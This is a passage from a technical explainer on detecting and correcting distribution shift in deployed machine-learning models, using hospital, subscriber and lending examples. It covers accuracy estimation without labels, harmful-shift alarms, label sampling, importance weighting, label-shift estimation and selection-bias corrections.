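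Unlike ATC, this method can give a team some warning that it is about to fail, because the team can check without labels whether the agreement rates lie on a line. But the match between the two lines is an observed pattern, and a change in P(Y|X) alone can break it without warning. Under the hospital's broader definition of the disease, any two models would have agreed exactly as often as before, so the method would have estimated no loss of accuracy.

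It also needs at least three models. These can be versions of a single network saved during training, which gave average errors of 2.2 and 3.6 points in two tests. Baek and colleagues found that the slopes and intercepts did not match for random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and the other non-neural models they tried, which limits the method's use on tabular data.

Some kinds of noise break the pattern too. In *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023) added random noise to CIFAR-10 photos. Models with about 92% to 95% accuracy on the clean photos ranged from 10% to 50% on the noisy ones. Test-time adaptation, which updates a model's parameters during use based on unlabelled incoming data, restored the linear pattern and cut the average estimation error from 12.0 points to 2.3. The estimate then applies to the adapted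 model, so it doesn't help a team that wants to keep its original model unchanged.

### Alarms for harmful shifts only

A hospital may not need an exact accuracy figure if it can get a reliable alarm when accuracy drops. Where labels arrive promptly, it can use a method that Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas published in 2022. The method tracks the model's average error since deployment and calculates a lower confidence bound for it after each case. These bounds form a confidence sequence, which means that all of them hold at once with a chosen probability, so the hospital can check as often as it likes. It raises an alarm when

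lower bound on error in use > upper bound on source error + tolerance.

If each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, whatever the type of shift. The tolerance lets the hospital ignore small losses. Because the average includes every case since launch, it can be slow to reflect a rise in error. If the tolerance is two points and the error jumps from 7.5% to 17.5% after 10,000 patients, the average does not pass 9.5% until another 2,500 patients have arrived.

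Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, adapted this test for unlabelled data. They trained a second model to predict the first one's errors, then used additional labelled data to choose a cutoff for predicted error, above which the test flags a case. They chose the cutoff that caught the most high-error cases while keeping the share of wrong flags below 20%. Once the first model is in use, the test tracks the share of cases it flags rather than the average predicted error, which would give an unreliable alarm because the predictions are usually poor.

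Some flagged cases have low error, so

share with high error ≥ share flagged − share flagged despite low error.

Without labels, nobody can measure the share of deployment cases that are flagged despite having low error. The test assumes that this share is no larger than it was in the source data. Suppose that 12% of source cases had high error, and that the test flagged 10% of all source cases, 8% with high error and 2% with low error. If it now flags 20% of cases, the assumption implies that at least 18% have high error, which is more than the original 12%. A more sensitive version compares the 18% with the 8% of source cases that were correctly flagged. Amoukou and colleagues proved that under this assumption, and with suitable allowances for sampling error, the test stays within its limit on false alarms.

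The limit fails if the second model predicts many errors in a new group where the first model makes few. If only P(Y|X) changes, the predicted errors stay the same and the test misses the harm.

In the largest experiment on natural shifts, the researchers trained income models on 2014 census data from each US state and Puerto Rico, then applied each model to the other regions from 2014 to 2018. The test detected 48% of the shifts that raised the model's error, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors detected only 1% of these shifts, and 19% of the alarms were false. The researchers counted any increase in error as harmful, however small, which partly explains why the test missed about half of the harmful shifts.

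Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, base their alarm on disagreement between models. When several models that fit the training data equally well make different predictions for new cases, the training data do not determine which prediction is right, and the deployed model may well be wrong.

To use Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M), developers first train a network whose last layer gives a range of plausible scores for each class instead of a single score. They then take many batches of held-out cases. For each batch, they draw many alternative sets of predictions from those ranges and record the largest share of cases on which any set disagrees with the network's main predictions. After deployment, D3M calculates this maximum disagreement for a batch of new inputs and raises an alarm if it falls within the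 top 10% of the recorded values.

If nothing has changed, about one batch in ten will therefore trigger a false alarm. Nguyen and colleagues also proved that an idealised version of the method rarely reacts to harmless shifts and, given enough data, detects harmful shifts that raise the maximum disagreement enough. The proofs cover two-class problems in which each input's correct label stays the same, so they exclude concept shift. The idealised version searches every model that fits the training data well, while the real one only samples alternative models.

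The table shows how often D3M detected three shifts known to reduce accuracy.

| Cases per batch | Heart disease records, different hospitals | CIFAR-10.1 photos | Tissue slides, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 25% | 45% | 93% |
| 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |

The heart disease results varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points for batches of 50. Detectron, an earlier method based on disagreement, detected 82%, 83% and 96% of the same shifts with 50 cases. But unlike D3M, it has to retrain models during monitoring and needs the original training data, which a hospital may be unable to keep indefinitely for privacy reasons.

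Nguyen and colleagues also trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days. Its performance barely changed in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model only on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data, performance fell clearly and D3M detected the drop. The other methods they tried also detected it, so D3M's few alarms in the later years are the more informative result.

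### Telling population changes from broken pipelines

An alarm does not identify what needs fixing. For example, a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave might find that its records show less listening than before. Users may have lost interest, in which case more of them will leave, or only the records may be wrong because a software fault replaced some listening counts with zeros.

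Leest and colleagues used this example to show how much a wrong guess about the cause of a shift can distort an estimate. They compared two methods. The first reweights the labelled users to resemble the new ones, which assumes that P(Y|X) is unchanged. The second, optimal transport, matches new records to labelled old ones and transfers their labels to the new ones, which assumes that only the recording of the data has changed. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of leavers the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct.

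| What changed | Assume no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A fault set half the users' activity to zero | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When both changed, each method did worse than assuming that nothing had happened.

Their own method, from October 2026, reproduces both changes on old data with known labels. Suppose the logs show that age is now missing for 60% of users. Engineers delete age from 60% of the labelled records and fill the gaps as the live system does. They then reweight the records so that features the fault did not affect, such as country, have the same mix as in the new data. They run the model on these records and compare its predictions with the known labels. Repeating the test without the fault shows how much a repair would help.

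With missing-data faults in the subscriber records, this method's estimates of accuracy were off by 3.0 points on average, compared with 4.9 for reweighting alone and 13.5 for assuming no change. Across the 12 public TableShift datasets, the average errors were 1.7, 2.6 and 3.4 points, respectively. For the F1 score of a loan default model with missing data, however, assuming no change was slightly more accurate than this method.

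The method assumes that each fault shows up in the logs and that nothing else has changed among users with the same unaffected features. In a simulation of 12 weeks at the music service, with labels arriving 37 days late, the method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of users leaving nearly doubled.

The method was more useful for deciding what to repair. In week 6, many user profiles failed to load, but fixing this would have gained little. In week 9, the method correctly identified an error in currency units as the most valuable repair, although it underestimated the benefit. In week 12, restoring out-of-date listening records would have lowered the F1 score. Leest and colleagues introduced all the faults themselves and, in the main experiments, identified them for the method, so its value in a live system is still untested.

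### What a few fresh labels buy

A random sample of labelled cases avoids all these assumptions about the shift. If reviewers check n randomly chosen cases and find an error rate p, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the true rate is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

Suppose they find that the hospital model is wrong about 17.5% of the patients they check.

| Patients checked | Errors found | 95% confidence interval |
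|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7 | 5.7% to 29.3% |
| 200 | 35 | 12.2% to 22.8% |
| 400 | 70 | 13.8% to 21.2% |
| 1,600 | 280 | 15.6% to 19.4% |

Ruling out the original error of 7.5% takes more than 40 labels, but 200 are enough. If the reviewers check only a small fraction of the hospital's patients, the width of the interval depends on how many they check and hardly at all on how many the hospital treats. With 50 labels, the margin of error is at most about 14 percentage points, whatever the shift. By comparison, ATC's estimates were off by an average of 18 points on objects of unseen subtypes.

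The sample has to be random because labels that arrive on their own often come from unusual cases, such as patients who return because they got worse. If staff act on the model's warnings, the recorded outcome may reflect the treatment as well as the original risk.

A simple random sample gives imprecise error estimates for small groups. If 10% of patients are older, a sample of 400 contains about 40 of them, and an estimated error rate of 30% in that group has a margin of error of 14 percentage points. If reviewers instead check 200 older and 200 younger patients, that margin falls to 6 points. They can still estimate the overall error rate by weighting each group's rate by its share of all patients. The margin for the overall estimate rises only from 2.6 points to 2.8.

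A hospital that labels a few random patients every week and checks the result each time needs a confidence sequence instead of the ordinary interval, and its margins are wider. One simple version subtracts

√(ln(t(t + 1)/α) / 2t)

from the observed error rate after t labels, where α is the chance that any of the bounds is ever wrong. With 400 labels and α = 5%, the margin is 13.7 points. The same kind of bound for a single planned check has a margin of 6.1. An observed error of 17.5% would therefore prove an increase from 7.5% in the single check, but not yet under continuous monitoring. Podkopaev and Ramdas use a tighter sequence that takes the variance of the errors into account, which helps most when errors are rare.

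### Monitoring in medicine

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found a surveillance plan for only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Hospitals might monitor the others themselves, but the paper describes existing checks as mostly manual and sporadic. They also tend to use averages, which can hide a decline in performance for one group of patients.

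They want hospitals to test separately for changes in the data and for loss of performance. The performance test would check whether the loss exceeds a tolerance based on what matters clinically, and it would have a known false alarm rate. They acknowledge that the shortage of labels is the main obstacle, and list how to choose which cases to label as an open research problem.

The FDA has begun to look for a shared approach. In November 2026, Marcus Schabacker, head of the nonprofit ECRI, said the agency had given ECRI a contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real-world use. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI is looking for US hospitals to help build the framework, which would measure devices' performance over time. Schabacker gave no timetable, budget or names of hospitals.

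ECRI has also extended its reporting network for medical device problems to cover AI, and has started to receive reports. These can reveal kinds of failure that nobody was looking for, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate, because staff report only the problems they notice and nobody counts the cases that went well.

Labels are even harder to obtain for AI systems that write clinical notes, because a clinician has to check each note against the evidence. One company's system drafts notes for more than a million patient encounters a week. Developers therefore use other AI models as judges, but *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which these judges performed poorly. In one study, judges did little better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with a fact removed. In another, on advice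 about treating children, they passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that clinicians review a random sample of the notes the judge did not flag, without seeing its verdict. If they find no serious errors in 300 such notes, they can be 95% confident that the serious error rate among unflagged notes is below 1%. The judge can also change when its developer updates the underlying model. Hospitals can detect this by having it periodically rescore the same set of clinician-labelled notes. If those scores change, the judge has changed, and that alone may explain a change in its ratings of new notes.

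## Reweighting training data to match deployment

A team that knows its inputs have changed may be able to correct for the change with labelled data it already has. Importance weighting counts some source examples more than others, so that the weighted data has the same mix as the target data. Shimodaira proposed it for covariate shift in 2000. The method needs inputs from deployment but no new labels. However, the team has to assume that part of the distribution stayed the same.

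### Why weighting works

Let p(x) be how common an input x is in the source, and q(x) how common it is in the target. Under covariate shift, P(y|x) is the same in both, so the expected loss of a model f on the target is

Σ q(x) P(y|x) L(f(x), y).

Multiplying and dividing each term by p(x) gives

Σ p(x) P(y|x) × [q(x)/p(x)] × L(f(x), y).

The second sum is an average over the source distribution in which the density ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x) multiplies each loss. A team can therefore estimate the target loss from n labelled source cases as

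(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

In the hospital example, younger patients make up 90% of the source and 50% of the clinic's patients, so each gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56. Older patients make up 10% and 50%, so each gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. Of the 1,000 labelled patients, the model was wrong about 45 younger and 30 older ones. The weighted error is (45 × 0.56 + 30 × 5)/1,000 = 17.5%, which is the clinic's true error rate.

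The price is precision, because 100 older patients now account for half of the estimate. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size,

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The hospital's effective sample size is 1,000² / (900 × 0.56² + 100 × 5²), or 360, so the weighted sample is about as informative as 360 equally weighted patients. The formula assumes that the losses vary equally in every group. They vary more among older patients, so the estimate is only about as precise as one from 268 randomly chosen clinic patients.

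To train a model for the target, a team minimises the weighted loss instead of the ordinary one. This helps only if the model is too simple to be right about every kind of input. Suppose a model ignores age and predicts the same disease risk for everybody. Ordinary training gives 10%, and weighted training gives 23%, the correct average for the clinic. A model that uses age learns 7% for younger patients and 40% for older ones with or without the weights. For linear models that can represent the true relationship, *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) proved that the expected target error of unweighted training is no higher than that of training with any degree of weighting.

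If P(Y|X) has also changed, the identity no longer holds. In the outbreak, weighting by age would give the same wrong estimate as average confidence did, 11% instead of 17.5%. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (Enabe and Provasi, 2026) gives an upper bound on target error that assumes covariate shift. On real tabular data, the bound held more or less reliably depending on how much the labels had also shifted.

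### Estimating the density ratio

The hospital could calculate its weights by counting patients in two age groups. With dozens of numerical features, almost no two patients are alike, so the team has to estimate w(x) as a function.

Most current methods estimate the ratio of p(x) and q(x) directly instead of estimating each density separately and dividing. *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection* points out that separate estimation tends to perform poorly because estimating a density is hard. Division can also magnify the errors. If a kind of patient makes up 0.2% of the source and the team's estimate is 0.1%, the weight is twice what it should be. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, list three main families of direct methods.

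Kernel mean matching chooses weights that minimize the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the weighted source sample and the target sample.

Least-squares methods fit a function r(x) to the unknown ratio. The average squared difference between r and w over the source is

avg_source[r²] − 2 avg_source[r × w] + constant.

By the weighting identity, the average of r × w over the source equals the average of r over the target. The team can therefore minimise

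avg_source[r²] − 2 avg_target[r],

which contains no densities at all. For older patients in the hospital example, this means minimising 0.1r² − 2 × 0.5r, and the answer is r = 5.

The third approach trains a classifier to tell source cases from target cases, as in the classifier-based test for drift. With n source cases and m target cases, Bayes' rule gives

w(x) = (n/m) × P(target|x) / P(source|x).

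If the samples are the same size, five in six of the older patients come from the clinic, so the odds are 5 to 1 and the weight is 5. Weighting needs accurate probabilities, whereas a drift alarm needs only a classifier that does better than guessing. Near the extremes, a small error in the probability can change the weight a great deal. A probability of 99% gives a weight of 99, and 99.5% gives 199.

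If the source and target distributions are very different, almost any classifier can separate them, and their density ratio becomes hard to learn. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) lists "telescoping" methods among the recent ways to address this problem. These methods construct a series of intermediate distributions, estimate the density ratio between each pair of neighbours and multiply the results.

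Enabe and Provasi split the error of a weighted estimate into a part that comes from having a finite number of labelled cases, which shrinks as that number grows, and a part that comes from errors in the weights, which does not. If the hospital wrongly believed that 40% of the clinic's patients were older, its weights would be 0.67 and 4, and as it added labelled patients its estimate would approach 15% instead of 17.5%.

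### Missing overlap and extreme weights

Weighting requires positivity, which means that every kind of input in the target has some chance of appearing in the source. If the original hospital never treated anyone over 80 and the clinic does, the weighted error describes only the clinic's patients aged 80 or under. Scaling the weights to average exactly 1 can hide this gap, because it redistributes the missing patients' share of the weight among the others.

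When overlap exists but is thin, the problem is milder. In the table, the clinic's share of older patients is fixed at half, while how many older patients the original hospital had varies.

| Older patients in the source | Weight of an older patient | Effective sample size of 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 5 | 360 |
| 1% | 50 | 40 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 4 |

In the last row, a single older patient decides half of the result.

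Shifts in several features compound. If five independent features each shifted as much as age did, the effective sample size would be 1,000 × 0.36⁵, or about 6.

For numerical features, the ratio may have no upper limit. Suppose a blood measurement follows a bell curve in both places, and its average is one standard deviation higher at the clinic. If x is the measurement's distance from the source average in standard deviations, the ratio is e^(x − 1/2), which grows without limit as x increases. The effective sample size of 1,000 cases is then about 368, and it falls to about 18 if the averages differ by two standard deviations.

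Much of the theory of importance weighting assumes that the ratio has a limit, or that the team knows it exactly. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, dropped both assumptions. They first estimate a relative ratio, which compares the target with a mixture of source and target:

q(x) / [(1 − α) p(x) + α q(x)].

The relative ratio can never exceed 1/α, so it is easier to learn than the ordinary ratio. With α = 1/2, it is 1.67 for the hospital's older patients and 0.71 for its younger ones. The method then caps the estimate slightly below 1/α and converts it back into an ordinary ratio, which turns 1.67 back into 5. The cap rises as the sample grows. The paper proves that a regression trained with these weights learns at close to the best possible rate, provided that very large ratios are rare enough and the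 team has far more unlabelled cases than labelled ones. It reports no experiments, so it does not show how much data a real application would need.

### Clipping and partial weighting

Teams often accept some bias to get more stable weights. Clipping replaces every weight above a limit with the limit. Partial weighting raises each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1, where 0 means no weighting and 1 means full weighting. In the table, each estimate of the clinic's error is the sum of the weighted errors divided by the total weight.

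| Method | Weight, younger | Weight, older | Estimated error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 1 | 1 | 7.5% | 1,000 |
| Partial weighting, λ = 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.24 | 11.3% | 800 |
| Clipping at 2 | 0.56 | 2 | 12.1% | 723 |
| Full weighting | 0.56 | 5 | 17.5% | 360 |

Only the last estimate is right on average. The two compromises are more precise, but they apply to a clinic where about a quarter of the patients are older, instead of half.

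For training, partial weighting can still produce the better model. The right amount depends on how noisy the data is, how large the shift is and how badly the model fits, none of which the team knows exactly. Zhang and colleagues therefore train linear models at several values of λ and average them. They choose how much each model counts in the average with a formula that estimates the combined model's error on the target.

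They tested this on US birth records, predicting birth weight in 2024 from 50 to 200 labelled births from 2016. For each sample, they measured how much the error of each of ten methods exceeded the lowest error among the ten. This excess error was 13% to 61% higher with full weighting than with no weighting, depending on the sample size. Clipping the largest tenth of the weights reduced full weighting's excess error by less than 2%. Averaging had the lowest excess error at every sample size. Its excess error was 8% lower than that of no weighting with 50 births, and 42% lower with 200.

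These differences were all small in absolute terms, with a largest gap between full weighting and none of about 0.003 squared kilograms. But the experiment shows that the standard correction can make predictions worse when labelled data is scarce. In simulations where the linear model was wrong, training without weights did well when samples were small and noisy, and stronger weighting became more competitive as the noise fell.

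### Weighting only what matters for the label

Some of the variation in weights does not help correct the error estimate. Suppose 10% of the original hospital's patients and 50% of the clinic's arrive by online referral, and that referral is unrelated to age or disease and has no effect on the model's predictions. Weights based on both age and referral would range from 0.31 to 25 and reduce the effective sample size from 360 to 130. Weights based on age alone would correct the estimate equally well.

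Jiao and colleagues try to discard such features automatically. They first train a network on labelled source data to compress each input into a few numbers that keep the information about the label. They then use a classifier that separates source from target to estimate the density ratio of those numbers, rather than of the full inputs, and train a predictor with the resulting weights.

If compressing an input loses nothing relevant to the label, the compressed input's weight is the average of the original weights over all source inputs that look the same after compression. This averaging removes useless variation in the weights and leaves the target loss unchanged. In one simple model, each irrelevant feature that shifts provably increases the main part of the error from ordinary weighting, but has no such effect when the weights are based on compressed inputs.

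The full method was the most accurate of the four versions of the procedure on all six datasets. On an artificial dataset of two crescent shapes, it scored 91%. The same learned features scored 85% without weights, and weights calculated from the original inputs lowered that to 82%. On photos of objects from four sources, the full method's gain over no weighting was only about two points.

Those photo results came from networks trained from scratch. When the networks were first trained on a large image collection, ordinary unweighted training beat the paper's method on three of the four photo sources, by 10 to 17 points. Good general features improved accuracy more than the weights did. The photos may also violate the covariate shift assumption, and the experiments used partial weights, while the proofs concern full weights.

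### Why the weights fade in neural networks

Large neural networks can often fit every training example, so they don't have to accept errors on some examples to reduce errors on others. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested how weighting affects such networks. They trained a network on 5,000 photos of cats and 5,000 of dogs, with weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs.

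Early in training, the weights on the training examples strongly affected how many test photos the network called dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had disappeared. Networks trained with very different example weights agreed with each other about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point. The pattern was similar for a language model that judged whether two sentences meant the same thing.

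Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a theoretical explanation. The simplest case is a linear classifier trained on data that a straight boundary can separate perfectly. With the usual loss, long training moves the boundary towards the one farthest from the nearest examples on each side. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and extra copies in the same place do not change which boundary is farthest.

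This also suggests that weights keep some effect when the network is stopped from approaching that final boundary. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, does this, and Byrd and Lipton found that it partly restored the weights' effect. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Removing some examples of a class did change the predictions, but it throws data away. Stopping training early also preserves some of the weights' effect. The language model needed more than 100 passes through the data for its predictions to settle, whereas developers typically fine-tuned it for three or four.

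A later reply puts the blame on the loss function. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, observed that the usual classification losses shrink exponentially as the score z for the correct class grows, roughly like e^(−z). Multiplying such a loss by a weight w gives

w e^(−z) = e^(−(z − ln w)),

which amounts to lowering the score by ln w. For a weight of 256 that is 5.5, a fixed amount that matters less and less as training drives the scores up. If the loss shrinks like 1/z instead, multiplying by w has the same effect as dividing the score by w, and this matters however large the score becomes.

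With losses of the second kind, weights still affected networks that had fit every training example. Accuracy on the target was up to 9 points higher than with the usual loss and weights. The best weights could be more extreme than the density ratio. In the linear model that Wang and colleagues analysed, a class that is one-tenth as common as the other in training, but equally common in deployment, should get about 1,000 times the weight, not the ten times that the ratio gives. Milder weights than the ratio suited Zhang and colleagues' birth data, but they were fitting small linear models to noisy data, which have the opposite problem.

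Most of this evidence concerns weights on classes. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication, again found that class weights had little lasting effect, but its test of covariate shift was inconclusive. The weights' effect fades only in training. A weighted error estimate, like the hospital's 17.5%, is as valid for a neural network as for any other model, and teams can use it to choose between models. Related weights can adjust prediction sets or correct for the probability of a past decision.

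### Label shift: recovering the new class proportions

Under label shift, the weight of a case depends only on its label and equals q(y)/p(y), the class's share of the target data divided by its share of the source data. But the team has no target labels from which to calculate q(y).

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, solve this with black-box shift estimation, which needs only the outputs of an existing classifier. Let ŷ be the classifier's output. It depends only on the input, and inputs within each class have the same distribution as before, so the classifier must make the same mix of right and wrong predictions within each class:

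q(ŷ|y) = p(ŷ|y).

Adding up over the classes gives the share of target cases that receive each output:

q(ŷ) = Σ p(ŷ|y) q(y).

The team can measure p(ŷ|y) on labelled source data and q(ŷ) on unlabelled target data, and then solve for q(y).

Suppose a classifier flags 90% of positive cases and 20% of negative ones, and it flags 27% of new cases. If π is the share of new cases that are positive, then

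0.27 = 0.9π + 0.2(1 − π),

so π = (0.27 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20) = 10%. The raw share of flagged cases would have suggested nearly three times as many. Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had used a similar correction as early as 1966.

The classifier has to respond differently to each class, though it doesn't have to be accurate, and the source data must include every class. With more than two classes, the first condition means that the confusion matrix, the table of how often each true class receives each output, must be invertible. A weak classifier makes the estimate noisy, because the formula divides any error in the flagged share by the difference between the rates at which it flags positives and negatives. With 1,000 new cases, sampling error in the flagged share gives π a standard error of about 2 percentage points in the example. If the classifier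 flagged 55% of positives and 45% of negatives, the standard error would be about 16 points.

The noise is worst for rare classes, because the team has few labelled examples from which to measure the rates. *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (Kimura, 2025) reduces this noise by sharing information between similar classes, such as cars and buses. Its method also gives a range of plausible proportions for each class instead of a single number.

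### Correcting the predictions

Suppose the classifier learned from data in which half the cases were positive. With 10% positive in deployment, the weights are 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for positives and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for negatives. The team could retrain with these weights, but in a neural network their effect may fade. It can instead correct the classifier's scores directly:

new odds = old odds × (0.2/1.8).

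A score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. The corrected odds are 0.44 to 1, a probability of about 0.31. A case the classifier used to call positive is now probably negative, and only original scores above 0.9 still give a probability above one half. The correction is simple arithmetic, but it works only if the original probabilities are accurate.

### Using the whole score

Black-box shift estimation usually reduces each score to a yes or a no, so scores of 0.51 and 0.99 count the same. The maximum-likelihood method uses the scores themselves. It chooses the class proportions that make the new inputs most probable, by maximising the average over target cases of

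log Σ f_y(x) q(y)/p(y),

where f_y(x) is the classifier's probability for class y. One way to do this is to correct every score for the current estimate of the proportions, average the corrected scores to get a new estimate, and repeat. If the example's classifier gave only two scores, one for flagged cases and one for the rest, the estimated share of positives would start at 50% and then run 30%, 22%, 17%, 15% and so on towards 10%. With only two scores, the method uses the same information as the black-box one and reaches the same answer.

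Maximum-likelihood estimation of label shift is more precise when it uses more detailed classifier scores. In *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested it on artificial data and two standard image collections. They found that its mean squared error could be 2 to 10 times lower than that of black-box shift estimation, depending on the size of the shift. When both methods used the same, less detailed scores, they performed similarly. The researchers concluded that the advantage comes from the information in the scores rather than from maximising a likelihood.

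The method needs a calibrated classifier. For this purpose, calibration means that among all source cases that receive the same set of class probabilities, each class occurs exactly as often as its probability states:

P(y = j | f(x)) = f_j(x).

Garg and colleagues proved that with a calibrated classifier and an invertible matrix of the kind the black-box method requires, the maximum-likelihood estimate approaches the true proportions as the data grows. Neural networks are often overconfident, which causes an error in the estimate that does not shrink with more data. In the two-score example, the calibrated scores are 0.82 for flagged cases and 0.11 for the rest. If the scores were 0.95 and 0.05 instead, the maximum-likelihood estimate would approach 24% positive instead of 10%. The black-box estimate would still be 10%, because it is calculated from measured error rates and does not use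 the classifier's confidence. Teams can first recalibrate the classifier on held-out source data, as Garg and colleagues did in their experiments.

### When the label-shift assumption is false

Both methods attribute every change in the inputs to new class proportions. The table shows what happens if this is wrong, using the three changes at the hospital, whose model flags 70% of sick patients and 5% of healthy ones. For the maximum-likelihood method, we assume calibrated scores based on a patient's age and the model's output.

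| Change | Patients actually sick | Black-box estimate | Maximum-likelihood estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak (label shift) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Half the patients are older (covariate shift) | 23% | 23% | 51% |
| Broader definition of the disease (concept shift) | 20% | 10% | 10% |

Both methods are right about the outbreak, where estimates based on the model's confidence failed, but neither notices the broader definition.

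At the clinic, the maximum-likelihood method greatly overestimates how many patients are sick. Older patients are much more common among the sick, so the large number of older patients raises its estimate. The detail that makes the method more precise under true label shift causes the error here. The black-box estimate, which uses only the share of flagged patients, is close to the truth by luck, but assuming label shift still overstates the model's accuracy. If 23% of patients were sick and the error rates within each class had not changed, the model would misclassify 11% of the clinic's patients, but it actually misclassifies 17.5%.

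A team can sometimes tell that the label shift assumption is false by looking for changes that new class proportions alone could not produce. At the original hospital, 40% of sick patients and 7% of healthy ones were older. Under label shift, the share of older patients at the clinic must lie between 7% and 40%. The actual share is 50%, so the assumption is false. A share of 30% would have been consistent with label shift but would not have proved it.

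## Learning when past decisions hide the labels

In 2012 the American online lender LendingClub issued 53,367 loans that have since been repaid or gone into default, and rejected 337,277 applications. Nobody knows whether the rejected applicants, 86% of the total, would have repaid. *Hidden Tails* (2026), which assembled these figures from public files, adds that even the recorded features are not fully comparable, because the credit department may have reduced the amount on an issued loan, while a rejected application shows the full request. To learn about the missing outcomes, a lender has to make assumptions about how its staff chose, use disagreements among them, accept a range instead of a single estimate, or pay for new labels.

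### Weighting labels by their chance of selection

If the recorded features explain the selection, a lender can use inverse propensity weighting. The propensity pᵢ is the probability that case i gets a label, and each labelled case counts 1/pᵢ times. With N cases in all, the estimated average loss is

(1/N) Σ Lᵢ / pᵢ, summed over the labelled cases.

A case with a propensity of 10% appears in the sum one time in ten, with a weight of ten, so on average it contributes its own loss.

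The less strict loan officer from the earlier example approved 90% of the 500 applicants with stable jobs and 10% of the 500 with unstable ones. On average, 22.5 of the approved applicants in the first group default and 12.5 in the second. If the officer recorded job stability, dividing each group's defaults by its approval rate gives a weighted total of 22.5/0.9 + 12.5/0.1 = 150 defaults per 1,000 applicants, which matches the true rate of 15%.

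Survey researchers have long used such weights. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) applied them to recommender systems, where people mostly rate films they expect to like. The researchers took a complete set of film ratings, revealed about 5% of them with a realistic bias towards high ratings, and scored several artificial recommenders. One wrongly predicted five stars for some films that users had given one star. Another made the same number of mistakes, but on films that users had given four stars.

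| Recommender | True average error (stars) | Estimate from visible ratings | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes one-star films for five-star films | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| Mistakes four-star films for five-star films | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

The unweighted estimate ranked the worse recommender far ahead because one-star ratings were rarely visible. But this experiment used the exact propensities, which developers have to estimate when users choose what to rate.

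Small propensities also make the estimate noisy. Chang and Wiens point out that doctors often use a threshold, such as whether a patient has certain symptoms, to decide whom to test, which pushes propensities close to 0 or 1. According to *A Survey on Causal Inference* (2020), the aims of the work that followed Schnabel and colleagues included reducing this noise, coping with sparse ratings and combining the weights with predictions.

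That combination is the doubly robust estimator. It starts with a predicted loss L̂ᵢ for every case, labelled or not, and uses the weighted labels only to correct the predictions:

(1/N) [Σ L̂ᵢ over all cases + Σ (Lᵢ − L̂ᵢ)/pᵢ over labelled cases].

The estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the propensities are right. For the less strict officer, suppose the lender has the wrong default rate for unstable applicants (10% instead of 25%), the wrong propensity (20% instead of 10%), or both.

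| What the lender gets wrong | Predictions alone | Weights alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Default rate | 7.5% | 15% | 15% |
| Propensity | 15% | 8.8% | 15% |
| Both | 7.5% | 8.8% | 11.3% |

The last row is probably the most common in practice. In *Doubly Calibrated Estimator for Recommendation on Data Missing Not At Random*, Kweon (2024) argues that recommender systems had relied on miscalibrated models for both parts, and reports better recommendations on real data after calibrating each.

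### Heckman's correction

None of these weights help if the officer used information that is missing from the record. Heckman's method addresses that case by modelling the selection and the outcome together. A case enters the data (S = 1) if

Zγ + u > 0,

and its outcome is

Y = Xβ + e.

Here Z and X are recorded features, γ and β are their coefficients, and u and e stand for everything unrecorded. If the same unrecorded traits affect both selection and outcome, u and e are correlated. Heckman assumed that they follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ, in which u has a standard deviation of 1 and e has a standard deviation of σ. The average outcome among selected cases is then

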